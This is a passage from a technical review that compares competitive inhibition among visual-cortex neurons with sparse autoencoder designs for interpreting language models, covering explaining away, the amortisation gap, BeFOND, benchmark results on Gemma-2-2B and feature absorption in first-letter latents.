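The anatomical evidence for amplification still needed an explanation. Sadeh and Clopath (2020), in *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, showed how neurons with excitatory connections to each other can still compete. Their simplest model has two excitatory groups, E1 and E2, and one inhibitory group. Excitatory connections within and between E1 and E2 have strength J, connections from them to the inhibitory group have strength αJ, and the inhibitory group's own connections have strength 2J. Stimulating E1 by one unit then changes the activity of E2 by

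[J + 2J²(1 − α)] / [1 + 4J²(α − 1)].

The first J is the direct connection. The next term covers the two-step routes. The excitatory ones add 2J², and the one through the inhibitory group subtracts 2αJ². If J is 0.5, the effect is 0.5 when α is 1, zero when α is 2, and about −0.17 when α is 3. The direct connection is equally excitatory in all three cases. Strengthening only the inhibitory group's output weakens the effect but never makes it negative, so whether it becomes negative depends on how strongly excitatory neurons drive inhibitory ones.

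Sadeh and Clopath then simulated a network of 400 excitatory and 400 inhibitory neurons with realistic receptive fields, in which similar neurons had stronger connections. Suppression between moderately similar neurons grew with their similarity, but nearly identical neurons amplified each other, which is close to the pattern in the mouse data. Similar neurons competed only when inhibition was strong and specific, not general. Inferring the effects in this network from its direct excitatory connections would give the wrong sign for most pairs.

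Competition of this kind does not show that the cortex is minimising the sparse coding objective. In Mackwood, Naumann and Sprekeler's *Learning excitatory-inhibitory neuronal assemblies in recurrent networks* (2021), a model network learned only to keep each excitatory neuron's firing near a fixed target for every stimulus, not to reconstruct an image or use few active neurons. Inhibition became specific only when learning changed the connections both to and from the inhibitory neurons. After learning, stimulating one excitatory neuron suppressed others with similar tuning.

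### Inhibitory neurons with matching preferences

More recent experiments suggest that the suppression runs through somatostatin (SST) cells, one of several types of inhibitory neuron in the cortex. Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, stimulated groups of excitatory neurons that preferred the same orientation while the mouse saw only a grey screen. SST cells became more active, especially those that preferred the same orientation as the group. Parvalbumin (PV) cells, another inhibitory type, became less active, whatever their preference. This is hard to reconcile with the model by Mackwood and colleagues, which assigns the specific inhibition to PV cells. The researchers then stimulated about ten SST cells with a shared preference, which mainly suppressed excitatory neurons with the same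 preference.

The outcome depended on how many excitatory neurons the experimenters stimulated. They trained a decoder on responses to real gratings and applied it to the unstimulated neurons. When they stimulated one or two cells, the decoder's estimates moved away from those cells' preferred orientation, as competition predicts. When they stimulated 10 to 100, the estimates moved towards it. Stimulating the larger groups still reduced average activity in the surrounding excitatory neurons, but it suppressed neurons preferring the perpendicular orientation more, so similarly tuned neurons gained only in relative terms. With one or two cells, the average effect did not differ between similarly tuned and perpendicular neurons, and the competition was visible only in the activity patterns that the decoder used.

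Oldenburg, Hendricks and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of recurrent circuits in the primary visual cortex*, stimulated groups of ten neurons and also found suppression on average, although neurons within 30 micrometres of a stimulated cell usually became more active. Tightly packed groups suppressed their surroundings more than scattered groups did. When the researchers divided the same number of laser pulses among 3, 10 or 33 cells, average suppression did not change significantly. This is compatible with Ogando and colleagues' finding, since average activity can stay the same while the orientation that the population represents changes.

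The most direct evidence of explaining away in these studies comes from stimulating SST cells while a mouse watched gratings. When the SST cells' preferred orientation was close to that of the grating, the decoder's error fell by about 27%. Its evidence for the orientations 45 degrees to either side decreased, while its evidence for the correct one held steady. Stimulating SST cells that preferred a very different orientation did not improve decoding. Because the researchers added the inhibition artificially, the experiment shows that these cells can suppress competing interpretations, but not how much they do so in ordinary vision.

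### Contrast and the sign of the effect

Neighbouring neurons in ferret V1 prefer similar orientations, as in primates, whereas mouse V1 mixes neurons with different preferences. In *Single-cell optogenetic perturbations reveal stimulus-dependent network interactions*, Kong, Barreto and colleagues (2025) stimulated single excitatory neurons in ferret V1 while showing gratings at two levels of contrast. The overall effect across all pairs was suppression, but at low contrast, nearby neurons with correlated noise amplified each other. At high contrast, suppression dominated at every distance. This shift toward suppression accompanied more accurate decoding of the grating's direction.

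In *Single-cell perturbations reveal adaptive, stimulus-dependent recurrence in visual cortex*, Kong (2026) reproduced the reversal in network models in which the coupling between excitatory and inhibitory neurons was stronger than the coupling among excitatory neurons. Sadeh and Clopath found competition under the same condition. The models predicted strong suppression from inhibitory cells, and experiments on those cells confirmed it. Both ferret studies are conference abstracts without effect sizes, so their effects are hard to compare with the 2.1% in mice.

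The locally competitive algorithm has no such switch, because two active units with a positive overlap suppress each other directly at any contrast. The ferret results therefore support competition for strong stimuli, but faint ones need a different model. But contrast can't be the whole explanation, because Chettih and Harvey found competition in mice at a contrast of just 10%. The discrepancy might come from differences in species, cortical layout or how strongly a given contrast drives the neurons, and nobody has yet run the same protocol in both animals.

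### Neurons with a preferred and a suppressing feature

Physiologists usually describe a visual neuron by what excites it. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied both the strongest and weakest responses of neurons in macaque V1 and V4, a later visual area. For each neuron they trained a neural network to predict its response to any image, then used the network to screen 1.2 million photographs. They kept the neurons whose responses the network predicted well, 443 in V1 and 205 in V4.

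Many of these neurons fired at a moderate rate even when the screen was blank, so their activity could go down as well as up. For such neurons, the photographs with the lowest predicted responses resembled one another, as did the most exciting ones. The similarity was statistically significant for the exciting photographs in 293 of 315 V1 neurons and for the suppressing photographs in 281. The suppressing feature might be a different texture, curve or combination of colours. In V4, a photograph's similarity to a neuron's most exciting and most suppressing images explained on average 23% of the variation in the neuron's predicted response, compared with 4% when the researchers used random images. Replacing only the exciting images or only the suppressing images with random ones also made the prediction worse. The team found the same kind of selectivity in mice.

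A label based only on the most exciting images therefore leaves out half of what such a neuron encodes. Features that suppress one neuron often excite another, as one would expect if the two competed, but these data don't show that they do. A feature can suppress a unit through negative weights even if the unit has no competitors. The feedforward networks that predicted the responses so well had no connections between model neurons, which illustrates the earlier point that responses to images can't show whether units compete.

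### Tuning curves in a competing population

The mouse data show that a tuning curve can be useful even where neurons compete. Chettih and Harvey fitted tuning models using only the grating and the mouse's running speed, without the activity of other neurons. For 6,061 of the 8,552 neurons, the predictions correlated at more than 0.4 with single responses held out of the fit. The researchers measured tuning in an intact circuit, so a neuron's measured response to a grating already includes whatever suppression competing neurons normally cause when that grating appears.

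Competition may even help a neuron's tuning curve predict its responses to a wider range of stimuli. Chettih and Harvey simulated two networks with the same input and overall inhibition, but inhibition depended on tuning in only one, where it was stronger between similarly tuned neurons. Both networks responded similarly to a single grating. The researchers then combined gratings at 60 and 120 degrees. The input to the neurons peaked at about 70 and 110 degrees, because neurons with intermediate preferences received some drive from both gratings. The network without tuning-specific competition responded with a thresholded version of this input. The competing network's response closely matched the sum of its responses to each grating alone, so its tuning curves still predicted how each neuron would respond.

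A tuning curve is less reliable when the activity of rival neurons changes in ways the original measurements did not include. Many rivals together can make a difference even though each has little effect. If a thousand neighbours each fired a few extra spikes, and their effects were independent and additive, the combined effect would typically be 0.021 × √1,000, or about two-thirds of a neuron's trial-to-trial variability. Effects that all had the same sign would add up faster. A change in contrast alters the activity of many neurons at once, and in ferrets it can also turn amplification into suppression, so a curve measured with high-contrast gratings may not hold for low-contrast ones. The curve also doesn't show how a neuron will respond when an experimenter stimulates or silences its neighbours. The same problem arises when researchers remove part of a language model.

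## Sparse autoencoders that read each feature from one projection

The SAEs that researchers most often use on language models are feedforward codes, like a layer of pointwise vision units. Anyone who has the encoder's weights can therefore predict a latent's value exactly without knowing anything about the other latents, but this doesn't establish that the value measures the feature correctly.

### How the encoders work

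Latent i has a list of weights wᵢ and a bias bᵢ. Its pre-activation for an activation x is a single number, vᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. The common designs differ in how they turn this number into the latent's value.

- **ReLU** encoders return vᵢ if it is positive and zero otherwise.
- **JumpReLU** encoders give each latent a threshold θᵢ. They return vᵢ in full if it exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise, so a latent can ignore weak inputs without also shrinking its response to strong ones.
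- **BatchTopK** encoders rank pre-activations during training, keeping only the largest across a whole batch of inputs. After training, users normally replace the ranking with a fixed threshold, and each latent then depends only on its own vᵢ.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe the geometry of reading a feature from one projection in *Projecting Assumptions*. The activations that switch on a ReLU or JumpReLU latent form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Such a latent can match a concept perfectly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

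The boundary doesn't have to be at right angles to the latent's dictionary direction, because an SAE learns its encoder weights separately from its dictionary. In the earlier two-direction example, the weights (1, −1.2) gave the right answer on both inputs, although the direction (1, 0) did not. Training can tilt a latent's weights in this way, away from the directions it most often competes with, but the same weights apply to every input.

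### The amortisation gap

Reading each feature from one projection is not enough to recover the correct code, even when that code is unique. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) compared the codes that an SAE encoder predicts with the best sparse codes for the same inputs. The difference is the amortisation gap. They proved that an encoder with one linear step followed by a nonlinearity must have such a gap if there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together. The gap remains even when the theory of compressed sensing, which deals with recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that exact recovery is possible.

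Suppose three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, at most two are active at once, and their strengths are never negative. Every point in the plane then has exactly one code, which uses the two directions on either side of it. Latent 1's output should depend on the strength of feature 1 but not on whether feature 2 or feature 3 is active, so its weights must be at right angles to both of their directions. In a plane, only zero weights satisfy both conditions, and a latent with zero weights can't measure feature 1.

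O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding methods on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between its codes and the true ones. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard SAE encoder when both were trained directly on the true codes. Per-sample sparse coding, which optimises the code for each input, scored highest when the methods were given the true dictionary but not the codes. When the methods had to learn both, it beat the SAE's codes by more than 10%. The gap grew in a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

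Their results on a real language model were less favourable to competition. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 Small, using a standard SAE, an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder, and the locally competitive algorithm. A language model wrote a label for each of 500 latents per method, and a second copy used the label to predict which new examples would activate the latent. The median F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was about 0.6 for the standard SAE and the competitive algorithm, and 0.83 for the SAE with the hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained the competitive algorithm poorly, so its score is weak evidence about competition itself. The hidden layer's success shows that an encoder can be improved without lateral connections, just as several layers of pointwise vision units can produce curved response surfaces.

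This result also bears on Bricken and colleagues' worry about methods that are "too strong". O'Neill and colleagues reply that an activation results from many rounds of attention and MLP computation, so limiting the encoder to a single layer is too restrictive. But a high labelling score shows only that a person could predict when the latent is active, not that the model's next layer can read the same feature.

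An ordinary SAE for images encodes each small patch separately, although an object usually covers several patches. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) let the encoder estimate part of each patch's code from its neighbours, and it recovered concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. Neighbouring patches in this method mostly support one another's features instead of competing, so an encoder that processes each patch separately misses useful evidence outside that patch's activation.

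### Why no single projection gives the exact probability

O'Neill and colleagues asked whether an encoder can recover a feature's strength. Vafaii and colleagues asked whether it can even give the feature's posterior probability, which is the probability that the feature is present given the activation. They assumed that each feature is present or absent independently of the others, and that the activation x is the sum of the present features' directions plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. They proved that if a feature's direction overlaps with another direction and is not parallel to it, no function of the form h(w·x + b) equals the feature's posterior probability for every x, whatever function of one number h is.

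The case of two features shows why. Call their directions f1 and f2, their overlap g = f1·f2, and their prior probabilities (before anyone sees the activation) π1 and π2. Define

L1 = log(π1/(1 − π1)) + f1·x − ½‖f1‖²,

and L2 in the same way for feature 2. L1 is the log-odds of feature 1, or the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence, if someone already knew that feature 2 was absent. It rises in a straight line with feature 1's drive, f1·x.

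Since nobody knows whether feature 2 is present, there are four possibilities to weigh. Relative to neither feature being present, feature 1 alone has a weight of e^L1, feature 2 alone has e^L2, and both together have e^(L1 + L2 − g). The last exponent includes −g because the two directions share some of the evidence, and adding L1 to L2 counts it twice. Dividing the total weight of the cases with feature 1 by the total weight of the cases without it, and taking the logarithm, gives

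log-odds of feature 1 = L1 + log[(1 + e^(L2 − g)) / (1 + e^L2)].

The second term corrects for the rival, feature 2. It is zero if the two directions do not overlap, and close to zero if feature 2 is clearly absent. If feature 2 is clearly present, the term approaches −g. For two directions of length 3 with a cosine of 0.8, g is 3 × 3 × 0.8 = 7.2. The correction can then lower the log-odds by up to 7.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which divides the odds by about 1,300.

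We can get test inputs from the earlier example by stretching its directions to length 3, which gives f1 = (3, 0) and f2 = (2.4, 1.8). We assume each feature has a prior probability of 10%.

| Activation | Drive of feature 1 | Correction for feature 2 | Probability of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 f1 | 7.2 | −0.33 | 54% |
| f2 | 7.2 | −2.39 | 13% |
| f1 + f2 | 16.2 | −7.10 | 92% |

Without the correction, feature 1 would have a probability of 62% on both of the first two inputs. With it, the feature is slightly more likely than not on one and unlikely on the other, even though its drive is the same. On the third input, the correction is almost at its limit, but feature 1 remains likely because its drive is much higher.

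Different weights would separate these particular inputs, but no fixed w works for every input. A function of w·x changes only when x moves along w, while the direction in which the log-odds of feature 1 change fastest varies with the input. That direction is f1 − c·f2, where c depends on how likely feature 2 is. When feature 2 is clearly absent or clearly present, c is near zero and the best weights point along f1. When its presence is uncertain, c can reach 0.95 in this example, which turns the best direction 67 degrees away from f1.

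The argument also explains the exceptions. If the directions are at right angles, c is always zero, and if they are parallel, subtracting one from the other gives a vector along the same line. Vafaii and colleagues extend the proof to any number of features. In almost every dictionary, neither exception applies to any latent. The result covers ReLU, JumpReLU and fixed-threshold BatchTopK encoders, as well as Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, and they usually read each latent in the same way.

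The proposition shows that a single-projection encoder can't be exact on every input, but it reveals little about how large the errors are. Vafaii and colleagues fitted the best possible encoder of this kind to a small problem in which rain wets both a lawn and a roof, while a sprinkler wets only the lawn. When they changed the roof from ambiguous to wet and kept the lawn equally wet, the exact probability that the sprinkler had been on fell from 29% to 3%, while the encoder's estimate fell only from 14% to 6%. Both estimates still correctly indicated that the sprinkler had probably been off.

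### TopK ranks rivals without subtracting shared evidence

The original TopK encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the others to zero. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on every other latent's pre-activation, so the proposition does not apply. Hindupur and colleagues describe this as competition and show that it gives latents more flexible boundaries, which can separate concepts by angle.

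Ranking is still much cruder than explaining away. Suppose three features have the unit-length directions (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the encoder uses these directions as its weights. If an activation contains feature 2 at strength 1 and feature 3 at strength 0.5, the drives of the three latents are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5. With k = 2, TopK keeps latents 1 and 2, so it wrongly includes feature 1 and misses feature 3.

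Sparse coding with a penalty of 0.1 identifies the correct features. As in the earlier example, latent 2 settles at 0.9 and reduces latent 1 to zero by subtracting the evidence they share. Latent 3 does not overlap with latent 2, so latent 2 subtracts nothing from it, and it settles at 0.4. TopK does not subtract shared evidence. It keeps the k latents with the highest scores, so it can drop a latent because an unrelated one scored higher, and the scores it keeps still include all the evidence shared with other latents. Raising k to 3 would restore feature 3 but would still falsely report feature 1.

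Training can reduce such errors by tilting the encoder weights, as it can for the other designs. Hindupur and colleagues point out another problem with the fixed k, which is that TopK allows the same number of latents for every input even though some concepts need more than others. Matching pursuit does remove shared evidence, because it picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next.

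### Many weak rivals and a few strong ones

How much this matters depends on the size of the overlaps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, note that random directions in D dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√D. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has activations with 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions of unit length would overlap by about 1/48, or 0.02.

Suppose 100 other features are active at strength 1. Their contributions to a latent's drive are positive about as often as negative, so they add up like random noise with a typical size of √100/48, or about 0.2. The latent's own feature contributes 1. If the noise is Gaussian and every latent has a threshold of 0.8, a dictionary of 524,288 latents would detect about 83 of 100 active features and produce about 32 false positives. These errors are not negligible, but they are spread over the whole dictionary,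 and a researcher can choose the threshold knowing only how large the noise is.

A single rival with a cosine of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the drive, four times the typical noise, whenever it is active at strength 1. This contribution always has the same sign, so collecting more examples does not average it out. A threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude many real but moderate activations of the feature. In this case, the researcher needs to know which feature the rival is and whether it is active on the input. Strong rivals are likely to exist for at least some features, since related features tend to have related directions.

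### An SAE without an encoder

Vafaii and colleagues built a method called BeFOND that replaces the encoder with competition between latents. Each latent i has a log-odds uᵢ, which corresponds to a probability rᵢ that its feature is present. With noise of standard deviation 1, the log-odds change according to

duᵢ/dt = fᵢ·x − ½‖fᵢ‖² − Σ (fᵢ·fⱼ)·rⱼ − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰),

where the sum runs over all the other latents. The drive, the suppression from rivals and the leak are much as in the locally competitive algorithm, except that the leak pulls each latent towards a reference value uᵢ⁰ at a rate set by β.

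This rule makes the competition selective, but the resulting probabilities are too extreme. With β at 1 and the reference held at the prior, feature 1 settles at probabilities of 62% and 0.2% on the first two inputs in the table, where the exact answers are 54% and 13%. This happens because each latent has a separate probability, so the method cannot represent that one of two features is present but probably not both. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the fixed-reference version eventually beats every single-projection encoder on average, provided the overlaps are not too large. For two features, the limit is an overlap of 4. The guarantee therefore does not cover the example, where the overlap is 7.2, or other cases where rivals compete strongly.

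In practice BeFOND also moves the reference to the latest estimate after each step. This lets evidence build up, but it counts the same activation repeatedly, so the final numbers are not ordinary probabilities of the features given that activation.

BeFOND also differs from an SAE in how it learns its dictionary. Plain gradient descent updates a feature's direction only when the feature is active, so it learns rare features slowly. BeFOND uses natural gradients, which rescale each update by its effect on the model's probability distribution and can cancel this dependence on frequency. In an idealised case with feature frequencies from 0.05% to 40%, Vafaii and colleagues' theorem implies that plain gradient descent takes at least 800 times as long to learn the slowest part of the dictionary as the fastest. A similar calculation for Adam, the optimiser most SAEs use, gives a factor of at least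 28. Any advantage of BeFOND could therefore come from its competition, its learning rule or both.

### Tests on synthetic features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench, a generator of artificial activations whose features are known. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others. Two-thirds belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The feature directions are close to random, and the cosine between a feature and its closest rival averages only about 0.15. By the same estimate as before, the active features add noise of about 0.2 to each drive. The benchmark therefore mainly tests interference from many weak rivals, and a good score does not show that a method can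 handle a rival with a cosine of 0.8.

Vafaii and colleagues varied the overlap by changing the number of dimensions. They matched each learned direction to a different true one and averaged the cosines. With 4,096 latents, BeFOND scored about 0.81 in 1,536 dimensions and 0.80 in 384, while JumpReLU scored 0.74 and 0.71. In 256 dimensions, JumpReLU fell to 0.56 and BeFOND still had the highest score.

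In 256 dimensions, BeFOND scored 0.281 without its lateral terms and 0.686 with only the suppressive terms restored. Keeping only the excitatory terms activated nearly every latent and scored 0.283. Suppression is essential to BeFOND, but the version without lateral terms also did much worse than a BatchTopK SAE, which has none and scored 0.49. An SAE can learn encoder weights that point away from latents that often interfere, whereas BeFOND always reads a latent along its dictionary direction and depends on competition to remove the interference. The ablation therefore overestimates how much a normal SAE loses by not having competition.

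In a second comparison, Vafaii and colleagues gave every method as many latents as there were true features. They also tested versions of the standard SAEs with improved training, including ways to revive dead latents (those that never activate). The detection score below is the F1 score for whether each matched latent is active at the right times.

| Method | Direction score | Detection score | Dead latents |
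|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, improved training | 0.81 | 0.68 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, improved training | 0.86 | 0.85 | 367 |
| Mean-field | 0.78 | 0.85 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0 |

Better training closed about 90% of the gap in direction score between JumpReLU and BeFOND, even though the improved JumpReLU still read each latent from one projection. The encoder's limits therefore did not cause most of BeFOND's original advantage on that score. A larger gap remained in detection, especially for the rarest quarter of features, where BeFOND scored 0.95 and the improved JumpReLU scored 0.73. A single-projection limit would produce this pattern, in which directions are roughly correct but latents are active at the wrong times. Differences in the number of active latents could also contribute.

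### Tests on Gemma

Vafaii and colleagues trained every method on activations from 50 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and scored each one on two tasks. RAVEL measures whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, while leaving its other attributes alone. Sparse probing measures how accurately one or five latents can identify a concept, averaged over 113 classification tasks. These are the results with 524,288 latents.

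| Method | Selective intervention | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.748 | 0.773 | 0.814 |
| Matryoshka | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.813 |
| Mean-field | 0.685 | 0.751 | 0.786 |
| BeFOND | 0.827 | 0.789 | 0.817 |

Small differences on these tasks can be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the tests on one unchanged SAE from the same layer of the same model and estimated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was about 0.004 for both selective intervention and single-latent probing, and 0.008 for probing with five latents. BeFOND's leads of 0.079 and 0.015 on the first two tasks are well above the threshold, but its lead of 0.003 with five latents is below it and could be noise. Chanin is also one of BeFOND's developers, but the thresholds come from a separate audit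 that criticized several other benchmarks in the same suite.

The results across tasks are consistent with competition putting more of a concept into a single latent. A classifier that can use five latents can combine them and subtract one from another, which partly makes up for a weaker encoder. The largest gain is in changing features, where a latent that mixes two attributes would alter both. BeFOND improved both parts of the intervention score, changing the intended attribute more often (0.800 against 0.719 for BatchTopK) and preserving the others better (0.854 against 0.776).

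BeFOND also needed about 6 million training tokens to match the single-latent probing score of a Gemma Scope SAE (one of a set Google released for this model) that was trained on 8 billion. However, it took 12 to 14 times as long as BatchTopK to process the same number of tokens.

### Competition does not explain the whole gain

The mean-field results suggest that competition alone did not produce BeFOND's gains. Like BeFOND, the mean-field method infers each latent's probability through repeated steps in which the latents influence one another, but it learns its dictionary with Adam. It scored below both standard SAEs on every measure in the Gemma table.

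Mean-field was difficult to train at that size, so this result does not show that competition is useless. Vafaii and colleagues had to limit its gradients and skip some batches, and its intervention scores varied far more between runs than the other methods' scores did. With 131,072 latents, it scored 0.734 on intervention, much closer to BatchTopK's 0.751, but competition still gave it no advantage.

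There is stronger evidence that the learning rule is a cause. On the synthetic benchmark, Vafaii and colleagues combined BeFOND's inference with ordinary gradient learning, so the latents still competed but the model learned rare features slowly. After 100,000 updates, this version had recovered the features less well than full BeFOND did after 1,000. They tuned the two versions separately, so the learning rule was not the only difference, but the gap is very large. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also points to the dictionary as a bottleneck, since better inference with an SAE's existing dictionary did not close the gap in recovering features.

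Competition probably matters more for changing a feature than for detecting it. Vafaii and colleagues ran BeFOND on Gemma for different numbers of steps. The first step amounts to a single projection, because its suppression comes from the starting probabilities, which are the same for every input. The activation determines which features suppress which others only in later steps. Probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, while selective intervention generally kept improving with more steps.

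## A first-letter feature that falls silent when a specific word appears

An ordinary SAE computes each latent separately, but training can still leave one latent inactive on exactly the inputs that activate another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in latents that seem to detect a word's first letter, and named it feature absorption.

The main example in "A is for Absorption" comes from a Gemma Scope sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 activates on most tokens that begin with S and identifies them with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe can detect the letter in the activation. Instead, latent 1085 activates, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

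Latent 1085 also carries first-letter information. Its dictionary direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption arises when one feature implies another. Let f1 be the direction for "starts with S" and f2 the direction for whatever is specific to the word "short", with both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Ignoring whatever is specific to "snake", the activation for "snake" is f1 and the activation for "short" is f1 + f2. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both activations perfectly in two ways.

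| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary directions | f1 and f2 | f1 and f1 + f2 |
| Encoder weights | f1 and f2 | f1 − f2 and f2 |
| Latent values on "snake" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Latent values on "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents over 100 tokens | 30 | 25 |

The last row assumes that 5 of the 100 tokens are "short", 20 are other words beginning with S, and 75 begin with other letters. Latent 2 has to be active on "short" in either case, because nothing else supplies f2. Since "short" always begins with S, adding f1 to latent 2's direction never adds f1 to a token that begins with another letter. Latent 1 would then supply a second copy of f1 if it stayed active on "short", so its encoder learns to subtract f2, and its value on "short" drops to zero. The reconstruction is as good as before, with one fewer active latent each time "short"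 appears.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider encoder weights of f1 − δf2 for latent 1 and a dictionary direction of f2 + δf1 for latent 2, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the total activity on "short" is 2 − δ, so a penalty on total activity favours more absorption at every step. In the proof, latent 2's direction grows longer as δ increases. If we fix its length at 1, as many SAEs do, full absorption lowers the total activity from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1.

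TopK encoders have no such penalty, but absorption frees one of their k places for another feature. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows for two latents that both kinds of objective favour absorption when the reconstruction is equally good.

Chanin and colleagues simulated an SAE with four latents, which recovered four independent features perfectly. When they made one feature appear only alongside another, absorption affected that pair and left the other two latents intact. Absorption was sometimes partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent had a value of 0.22 with both features at full strength, and zero once the general feature fell to 0.75. Absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, with the general latent's value falling from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both. A general latent can therefore have a low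 value even when its feature is fully present, because a specific latent partly represents that feature.

### How Chanin and colleagues measured absorption

Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word's token, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. They then looked for the SAE latents whose encoder weights best matched each probe, and usually one or two stood out clearly. No SAE matched the probes' accuracy. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents were rarely wrong when active but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they missed fewer words but were wrong more often.

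Some misses are harmless and come from feature splitting. One SAE, for example, had a latent for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L", which together cover the letter. A researcher can easily spot both parts. To allow for splitting, the team grouped several latents under one letter when each added latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

They then looked for words on which all of a letter's latents were inactive but the probe was right. For each word, they estimated how much ablating each active latent would change the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. They counted a case as absorption if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the second-largest effect by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

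On "short", ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. Latent 1085 presumably carries other information about the word, which the ablation also removes, so the team repeated the ablation after removing the probe's direction from the latent. The effect was no longer significant, which shows that the model was using the first-letter part.

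The researchers tested every Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents that was trained on the model's residual stream, up to layer 17. They also trained their own SAEs on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found absorption in every SAE. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or fewer active ones, and it varied widely from letter to letter. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49, measured with a later version of the test, for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active per token.

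### Why absorption is not explaining away

Explaining away happens between alternative explanations, such as the phone and the doorbell. "Short" is not an alternative to beginning with S, because recognising "short" should make "starts with S" certain. Explaining away therefore doesn't account for latent 6510's silence, even though that silence looks like unit 1's in the two-direction example.

Sparse coding with the correct dictionary gives the right answer. The directions f1 and f2 do not overlap, so neither unit suppresses the other, and with a penalty of 0.1 both settle at 0.9 on "short". Absorption replaces f2 with f1 + f2, which has a cosine of 0.71 with f1, and this creates an overlap that was not in the data. If we scale f1 + f2 to length 1 and run sparse coding with this altered dictionary, unit 2 settles at 1.31 and leaves unit 1 with 0.07, which is less than the penalty, so unit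 1 is silent again. Better inference therefore does not repair a dictionary that has already absorbed the feature.

The two latents don't interact when the SAE runs. Their competition is in the weights the SAE learned during training, and the language model need not contain anything like it. The probe finds the S direction in the activation for "short", and the ablation test shows that later layers use it.

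### What absorption does to each use of a latent

The texts that most strongly activate latent 6510 all contain words beginning with S, so "words beginning with S" looks like the right label. Checking these texts can reveal words that activate the latent but don't begin with S. It can't reveal words beginning with S that fail to activate the latent, and automated checks can overlook these too. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, checks a label against texts that activate the latent and some random texts, which will seldom include a particular absorbed word. As Karvonen and colleagues enlarged their SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, labelling scores generally rose, although absorption got worse in every design but one, where it barely changed.

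A latent can be silent even when its feature is present. The misses are concentrated on particular words, so a detector that misses "short" once will tend to miss it every time, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show this. Chanin and colleagues point out the danger for anyone who relies on a latent to track bias or deception. A probe trained on the whole activation avoids the problem if labelled examples exist. Without them, a researcher could measure the SAE's whole reconstruction along latent 1's dictionary direction. Absorption doesn't change this measurement, which is 1 on "short" in the two-latent example, where latent 1's own value is 0. However, other overlapping latents interfere with it.

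An attribution graph for "short" would show the letter S coming from latent 1085 and nothing from latent 6510. A reader could conclude that the model has memorised the spelling of this one word, when it may be using the same first-letter direction as for every other word. A complete account of how the model finds first letters would have to include the general latent and a latent for each absorbed word.

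Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name the wrong letter by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and raising another letter's latent to its usual value. In the best SAEs the edit often worked, but its effect varied widely between words, changing the model's answer completely for some and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting a latent to zero has no effect when the latent is already zero. The experiment did not rule out other causes.

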